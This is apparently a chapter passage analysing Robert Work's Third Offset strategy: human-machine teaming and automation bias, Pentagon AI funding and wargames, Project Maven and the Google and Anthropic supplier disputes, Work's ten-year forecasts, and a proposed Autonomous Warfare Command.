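Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, agreed with Work that full automation was out of the question. In *Man, the Machine, and War*, published in War on the Rocks, he cited the "irony of automation", in which replacing people to make work easier often creates unintended problems. But he thought effective human-machine teams would be hard to build. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had proposed the idea of such teams in 1960. In his "man-computer symbiosis", people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work, and he used battle planning as an example.

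Elkus saw both technical and psychological obstacles. Machines were often brittle, people had limited attention, and each side would have to learn how the other worked. He expected the most difficulty with machines that adapt. The chess amateurs succeeded partly because they had studied their programs long enough to know the weak spots, but an operator whose system receives new software between two missile salvos can't build up that kind of knowledge.

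Pilots have often trusted machines too little. A later War on the Rocks article describes a system that automatically steers an F-16 away from the ground when it is about to crash. Pilots left the system on during most missions only after several policy mandates and changes of personnel. In a DARPA programme on automated air combat, one pilot kept switching off the AI before it could act.

Work knew about this problem. In a 2020 discussion with Scharre (CNAS, *Transcript from Military AI Applications*), he said that lack of trust was one of the things holding the Pentagon back. He recalled that Israeli soldiers in the 1973 war were reluctant to use newly delivered American anti-tank missiles because they had never trained with them. An audience member then asked about operators who trust an AI system too much. Work said everyone was aware of this, but his answer was mostly about testing algorithms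 for unexpected behaviour and then building operators' trust. That doesn't solve the questioner's problem. If testing makes a machine more reliable, people may check it less carefully, and training them to trust it could add to the effect.

This tendency, called automation bias, is central to the disagreement between Scharre and two philosophers, Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke. Scharre argued in a 2016 law journal article that people versus automation was a false choice, because a team could have the machine's speed and the person's flexibility. In his view, as summarised in Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea*, the person would act as a fail-safe and moral overseer. One of his models for such a team was C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without human help, but military doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement,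 to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, suspect that the operator of this system is not in charge. If the operator almost never overrules the machine, the machine is making the decision. They call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body. Neither side reports how often operators stop the gun when it is about to make a mistake, which we would need to know to settle the question.

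Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs to spread because AI has advanced faster than robotics. In Amazon's warehouses, software already decides what workers should fetch and where they should go, while the workers do the lifting. An artillery battery could develop in the same way. People would still have to tow, place and load the guns, but a machine could find and rank the targets. Soldiers might at first treat its recommendations as advice. As the machine improved, ignoring it would put other soldiers at risk, and its advice would gradually acquire the force of an order. (Ukraine's use of ground robots suggests that machines may take over some of the physical work too.)

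The two philosophers find this troubling, partly because a machine can't respect the people it sends to their deaths. But they admit that human commanders also use soldiers as means to an end, and that minotaurs might win battles and save lives. They also admit that the contrast is exaggerated, since a human officer may command the machine that directs a squad. Their argument is strongest against the assumption that a person in the team will stay in control, because the commander in Work's missile example could easily end up approving whatever the machine suggests.

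In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre gave a better example of what a person can add. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Petrov used knowledge from outside the system, which a machine designed only to read the sensors would have lacked. We can't tell from one success how often people overrule correct warnings, but the stakes can justify a human check even if it makes the average decision slower or worse.

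### Would authoritarian states automate more?

Work's case was partly political. He hypothesized that authoritarian governments will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as the weak link and do not trust them. He cited the Soviet plan for a network of sensors and long-range weapons, which he said was going to be completely automated. He also quoted General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, as saying that a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations on its own might soon be possible. Work predicted that Americans who had grown up with modern technology in a democracy would beat opponents who had grown up with it under an authoritarian government.

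Neither example shows that distrust was the motive. Gerasimov, as Work quoted him, described a possibility and gave no political reason for it. The Soviets may have wanted automation for speed, as Americans did. War on the Rocks notes that DARPA also worked on AI to automate missile defence and parts of military command during the Cold War, and that this worried people at the time.

The interwar German army, Work's own model, is a stronger objection. It trained its people in mission command, which gives junior leaders a goal and lets them decide how to reach it, and it served a dictatorship when it defeated democratic France in 1940. Breaking Defense, arguing Work's case, pointed out that the French had more tanks, with better armour, but lacked tank radios and independent-minded commanders. An authoritarian government can evidently trust its officers in battle while denying its citizens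 political freedom.

The evidence on China is thin and mixed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre mentions that some Chinese scholars have written about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which war becomes too fast for people to control. That fits Work's prediction that rivals would consider removing people, but the reason is speed rather than distrust, and Scharre thinks the same pressure could affect any military. China's November 2026 statement about human control is weak evidence of how its forces would fight. Distrust could also push a government toward or away from automation. Machines don't desert or join a coup, but a ruler who wants to control everything may be just as unwilling to let a machine act on its own.

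Even if the hypothesis is right, the United States benefits only if human-machine teams beat full automation. If they don't, distrust of people would push authoritarian states towards the better weapons. Work saw this danger. Scharre recalls him asking how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" whose decisions are worse but faster. In the speech, Work was more hopeful about rivals who copied the American approach, saying they would have to give their people more initiative, which might make their armed forces more democratic. In November he had gone further and said such changes would spread to their societies and make war less likely. He offered no evidence for this, and the German example counts against it.

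At the end of the CNAS session, the defence journalist Sydney Freedberg asked whether the United States had any institutional or cultural strength that China or Russia could not copy. Work claimed a "marked advantage as we start" in people, and gave the example of Cold War submariners who, bored on long patrols, built a device that measured the electrical resistance of sweets to find the ones with peanut butter. He would not promise that the advantage would last. If rivals became better at empowering junior leaders and letting them fail, he said, "that's going to be a problem". Scharre had told Breaking Defense that if people were the main American advantage, institutions were the main disadvantage.

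Access to the same machines could shrink the American advantage in people even if rivals never improved their own. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled his advantage in calculation. This was one short match, and Kasparov thought creativity mattered even more under those conditions. But Work expected AI to be available to everyone, so the American lead would have to come from skills that the machines don't supply to both sides.

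## What the Pentagon did with the programme after 2015

Work wanted to spend the last year of the Obama administration testing the five technologies, so that the next administration could decide which ones to pay for. He did not plan to buy much new equipment at first. In February 2016 he told Breaking Defense (2016) that the Pentagon needed another year of thinking before it made "any firm bets".

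### Money and wargames

In the CNAS speech, Work said that wargames, experiments and demonstrations would cost about $12 billion to $15 billion, and he linked the sum to the 2017 budget. Defense Daily's *DoD Pledges Roughly $13 Billion For Third Offset Strategy Wargaming, Experimentation* reported this as a single year's spending. The request sent to Congress two months later included only $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in fiscal 2017, with $18 billion over five years, according to Inside Defense. Work was probably referring to the five-year plan that comes with each Pentagon budget. More than $6 billion was for classified work, so outsiders can't tell how much went to testing.

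Even the $3.6 billion figure depends on a broad definition of the Third Offset. Katherine Blakeley of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, complained that people were calling anything high-tech part of it. CSBA's *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President* used a narrower definition and put spending at only about $1 billion, out of a Pentagon budget of more than $600 billion. The Pentagon's whole request for research and development that year was $72 billion, a real increase of less than 1 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017).

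The small sums were partly deliberate. Greg Grant, one of Work's aides, told Gentile and colleagues that Work had learned from the 1970s that Pentagon leaders can't simply order the services to drop existing programmes, and that it was better to start small and persuade people with results. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, worked this way. Its budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016, and ExecutiveGov reported that the office expected $907 million for 2017. Its best-known achievement was adapting the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, to sink ships as well, which addressed a real shortage cheaply but had little to do with AI.

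The Pentagon planned to use wargames to learn what the new technologies were good for. *Wargaming and Requirements Effort to Incorporate Third Offset Strategy* (Ierardi, 2016), a Joint Staff briefing from March 2016, repeated Work's five components and put wargaming first among the ways to decide what to do next. In a February 2015 memo, Work had complained that the Pentagon's ability to test ideas through wargames had declined. He asked for games set up to five years ahead, five to fifteen years ahead, and more than fifteen years ahead. He and General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, moved some of the services' wargaming money into a central fund. Anyone who wanted a grant had to post preliminary findings in a shared archive, because the services had mostly kept their results to themselves until then.

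Selva said in October 2017 that the archive held a "fairly robust" set of conclusions and that there was no shortage of applicants. This shows that the fund produced more wargames and more sharing. Gentile and colleagues report no results that would establish whether the games supported the five components.

*Wargaming the Third Offset Strategy* (Norwood and Jensen, 2016) cites Work's speech and proposes a series of games, but does not describe any that Norwood and Jensen had run. Officers at military colleges would play campaigns based on current war plans, with the new technologies added and an opponent trying to win. Organisers would record each decision and the reasons for it. They would run separate games for single battles and whole campaigns, since a weapon that wins a battle may not change what a campaign can achieve. A much larger group would then criticise the resulting ideas, and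 military units would try them in the field. Norwood and Jensen suggested, for example, that every Army brigade submit one idea that would fundamentally change how it operates.

This design is sensible, partly because it lets people outside Work's circle look for flaws. However, according to the article, which appeared ten months after the speech, the military had still not agreed on a successor to AirLand Battle. Work had said the tests would "verify that our hypothesis on these five components is sound", but the public record contains no such verification.

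### The label disappears

Work ran the Third Offset mainly through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, a quarterly meeting of senior officials from across the department. Many came at first only because Work, the deputy secretary, chaired it. People who talked to Gentile and colleagues said the services were especially reluctant because they feared that money for new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships.

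James Mattis, who became defense secretary in January 2017, didn't use the label. He told Selva that the Third Offset was a way to get new capabilities on which strategies could be built, not a strategy itself. Work left that July. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel only once, and it held its last meeting in the summer of 2018.

By then the Pentagon had a new National Defense Strategy. It ranked competition with other states above terrorism, called China a strategic competitor, and listed AI and autonomy among several important technologies. Work told the RAND team that he regarded it as essentially the Third Offset. Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon strategy official, said the department could not have written it without Work's effort, but that it was broader and less focused on technology than the Third Offset.

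Gentile and colleagues count the 2018 strategy as a success for Work, but they concede that nobody can show a direct link. Most of their evidence comes from people who had worked on the Third Offset and had reason to think well of it. They write that the effort would be difficult to call a success if it were judged as a bet on a few technologies such as AI and autonomous vehicles. So the Pentagon accepted Work's view of the threat sooner and more completely than his proposed response. Russia's behaviour and China's growing forces might have led it to the same view without him.

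The case for influence looks stronger for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI through the department. At the one meeting that Shanahan chaired, the panel briefed him on Project Maven and explained why AI should be a priority. Kathryn Harris, who had worked on the Third Offset, believed that this led to the centre and that one could "draw a direct line" to it from the panel. In the 2020 discussion with Scharre, Work instead said the centre came about because the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers under Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended one. The two accounts are compatible, and Work's circle probably had some influence by either route, because Ashton Carter, the defense secretary from 2015 to 2017, had created the board as part of the same push for innovation.

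### Project Maven and the Google protest

Project Maven was the first prominent test of Work's view that the military would have to get its AI from commercial companies. Work set it up in a memo of 26 April 2017. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven was to use machine learning to process it quickly for the campaign against the Islamic State. This was much easier than detecting a covert invasion, because the Pentagon had huge amounts of footage to train the software on and analysts could check its results against the same footage.

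Google was one of the companies that helped. In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees said in a signed letter that Google should not be in the business of war. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Work, by then out of office, replied that the employees were ignoring the lives the project might save. He also thought Google was inconsistent in refusing the Pentagon while running an AI centre in China, where he expected the military to obtain the results.

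The first reply fairly answers people who thought Maven would do only harm, but not those who objected to taking part in war at all. The second is weaker because a contract to analyse drone video for an air campaign helps a military directly, whereas a research centre in Beijing might help the Chinese military indirectly.

Gentile and colleagues call Google's withdrawal a blow to the Pentagon's plan to rely on civilian technology companies, but the plan survived. Other companies took over the work, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Google had dropped its ban on weapons work three months earlier.

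Work complained in 2020 that Maven was confined to the intelligence side and had not reached the troops he wanted to impress. But in March 2026 the Washington Post reported that American forces were using the system to find and rank targets in the war with Iran. In September Defense One wrote that Maven was becoming the Pentagon's "everything app".

Work was right about where the technology would come from. He was apparently also right that rivals would get it. According to another Defense One headline from that month, Russia was using American-built AI to make killer drones.

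### What happens when a supplier sets conditions

In the 2015 speech, Work treated access to commercial AI mainly as a problem of speed and business practice. Asked about it at CNAS, he pointed to a venture fund modelled on the CIA's and to the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, an office that matched technology companies with military customers. The unit aimed to sign a contract within about 60 days. Raj Shah, who ran it from 2016, said it started a project only if part of the military would put up its own money, since otherwise the need wasn't a real priority.

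Faster contracts help when the government is slow to buy from a willing company, but not when the company will sell only for some purposes. In the dispute of early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already supplied the military, and its Claude models were part of the Maven system, but it insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court.

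The government's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a commander can't plan around software whose maker might object in the middle of a war. The company's best argument is that it knows where its models fail, and that any manufacturer may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the government can reject the terms and buy elsewhere, as it did after Google left. It is harder to justify punishing a company for offering terms the government doesn't like, unless the software actually endangers other users.

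Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons resembles the principle Work stated in 2015, though Anthropic based its condition on the current limits of the technology. Neither the Google case nor the Anthropic case shows that the Pentagon can do without commercial AI. If anything, the Anthropic dispute was so bitter because few companies make the strongest models and the military already depended on one of them. Work expected AI to be available to everyone, and he seems not to have considered that a supplier might set conditions specifically for the Pentagon.

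### Work's complaint about the pace

In the discussion with Scharre, which CNAS hosted on 29 April 2020, Work said the Pentagon had not yet "fully committed" to a future built around AI and autonomy. He was encouraged by the many experiments but saw no application that every soldier wanted. He said guided munitions had been easy to sell, but it was much harder to tell a soldier exactly what AI would do for him.

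He also thought the funding was too small. Quoting from memory, he put the 2021 budget at about $750 million for AI research and up to $1.8 billion for autonomous vehicles, out of a total of $740 billion. Together these came to about a third of one percent of the total, and he wanted at least ten times as much. He said that if he were deputy secretary, he would hold back 5 percent of the defence budget while the services made their plans, then give it to those with the best ideas for using autonomy. That would have been about $37 billion, far more than the Third Offset received while he was in office.

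Small companies had to wait weeks between briefings. An official who liked a company's idea would ask it to come back in two weeks to brief the boss, who would then send it to a three-star officer with no free time for another three weeks. Each delay could put a company with little cash out of business. The Navy could not get money for unmanned ships until it explained how it would use them, but it said it needed some of the ships to work that out.

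Work was harsher in a later keynote, while he was vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. AFCEA's *A Lack of Major Movement Toward Human-Machine Teaming* quotes him asking, "Where is the urgent change at significant scale?" He wanted much more direction from the top and complained that each service was pursuing its own programmes. His criticism applied partly to his own methods, because small projects had won people over, as he had hoped, but had not added up to a large programme five years after the speech.

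### The ten-year forecasts

At CNAS, Work made two predictions for December 2025 that were really standards for the Pentagon to meet. He said "shame on us" if, in ten years, the first thing "going through the door of a breach" wasn't an unmanned system, or if unmanned systems didn't outnumber Army and Marine ground units.

The military met the first standard early for actual doors, at least in a small way. Navy SEALs were losing people to gunfire as they entered buildings, and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental found five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who could help. One small drone blew the door open, and a second flew in to map the room and locate the people inside. The contract cost $1.5 million, and Shah said the technology was ready within a few months.

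A breach can also mean a path opened through mines, wire and ditches under enemy fire, which is probably closer to what Work meant, since he was answering a question about ground combat. In 2020 he described an Army experiment in which robots did the whole job. They were clumsy, but no soldier had to go near the obstacle. Work said the soldiers who took part wanted a robot to go first "10 years from now", which would be about five years after his original deadline. By the end of 2025, the Army still did not normally send robots first when breaching.

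Ukraine came closer in combat. In December 2024 its Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry. In July 2025 another unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, said it had captured a position and taken prisoners using only unmanned systems. Ukraine was short of soldiers, and drones made it deadly to cross open ground on foot, so it had a much stronger reason to send machines than an American brigade in training did. Human operators steered most of these robots by remote control, so the attacks support Work's forecast about unmanned systems better than his claim that AI would be the decisive technology.

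The second standard is hard to judge because Work compared the number of vehicles with the number of units without saying how large a unit he meant. The Pentagon already owned about 7,500 drones in 2012, most of them small and launched by hand. The Army and the Marines have only several hundred battalions, so if Work meant battalions, they had already met the standard when he set it.

A stricter reading would count squads, of which there are many thousands. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered that every Army squad have small expendable attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026, which implies that many still had none. The Replicator programme, which began in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. On this reading the United States probably missed the target or met it with little to spare, and it certainly did not have the force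 full of robots that Work was trying to describe.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth took a much larger step and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are permanent headquarters that direct forces from several services in one region or for one kind of task. This one would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer.

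An internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets the timetable. The planning team, called Project Agincourt, had to send instructions to the forces by 4 December and tell the services to create career fields for robotics specialists. It must consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year, and the Pentagon must give the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, almost nine months before the command is due to start work. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

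Some of this looks like Work's plan. Hegseth is pushing from the top, as Work thought a deputy secretary should, and wants to override divisions between the services. The head of Project Agincourt, Owen West, is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the permanent successor to the experimental office of Work's time. Even the name tells an offset story: at Agincourt in 1415, an outnumbered English army used the longbow to defeat the French. (Vincent points out that France won the war.)

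The differences are at least as important. Work started with AI and put human-machine teams at the centre. According to the memo, the new command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used. That supplies some of the economic logic that Haddick found missing in 2015. But it also moves away from the idea of an offset, because building many cheap drones is a way to compete in numbers, and China can manufacture drones too.

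None of this shows that the speech led to the command. The war in Ukraine gave the Pentagon an obvious reason to want cheap drones, whatever Work had said. Work's panel depended on its chairman and ended about a year after he left. But if Congress establishes the command by law, a later defense secretary who lost interest in it would still have to fund it, staff it and ask Congress before closing it.
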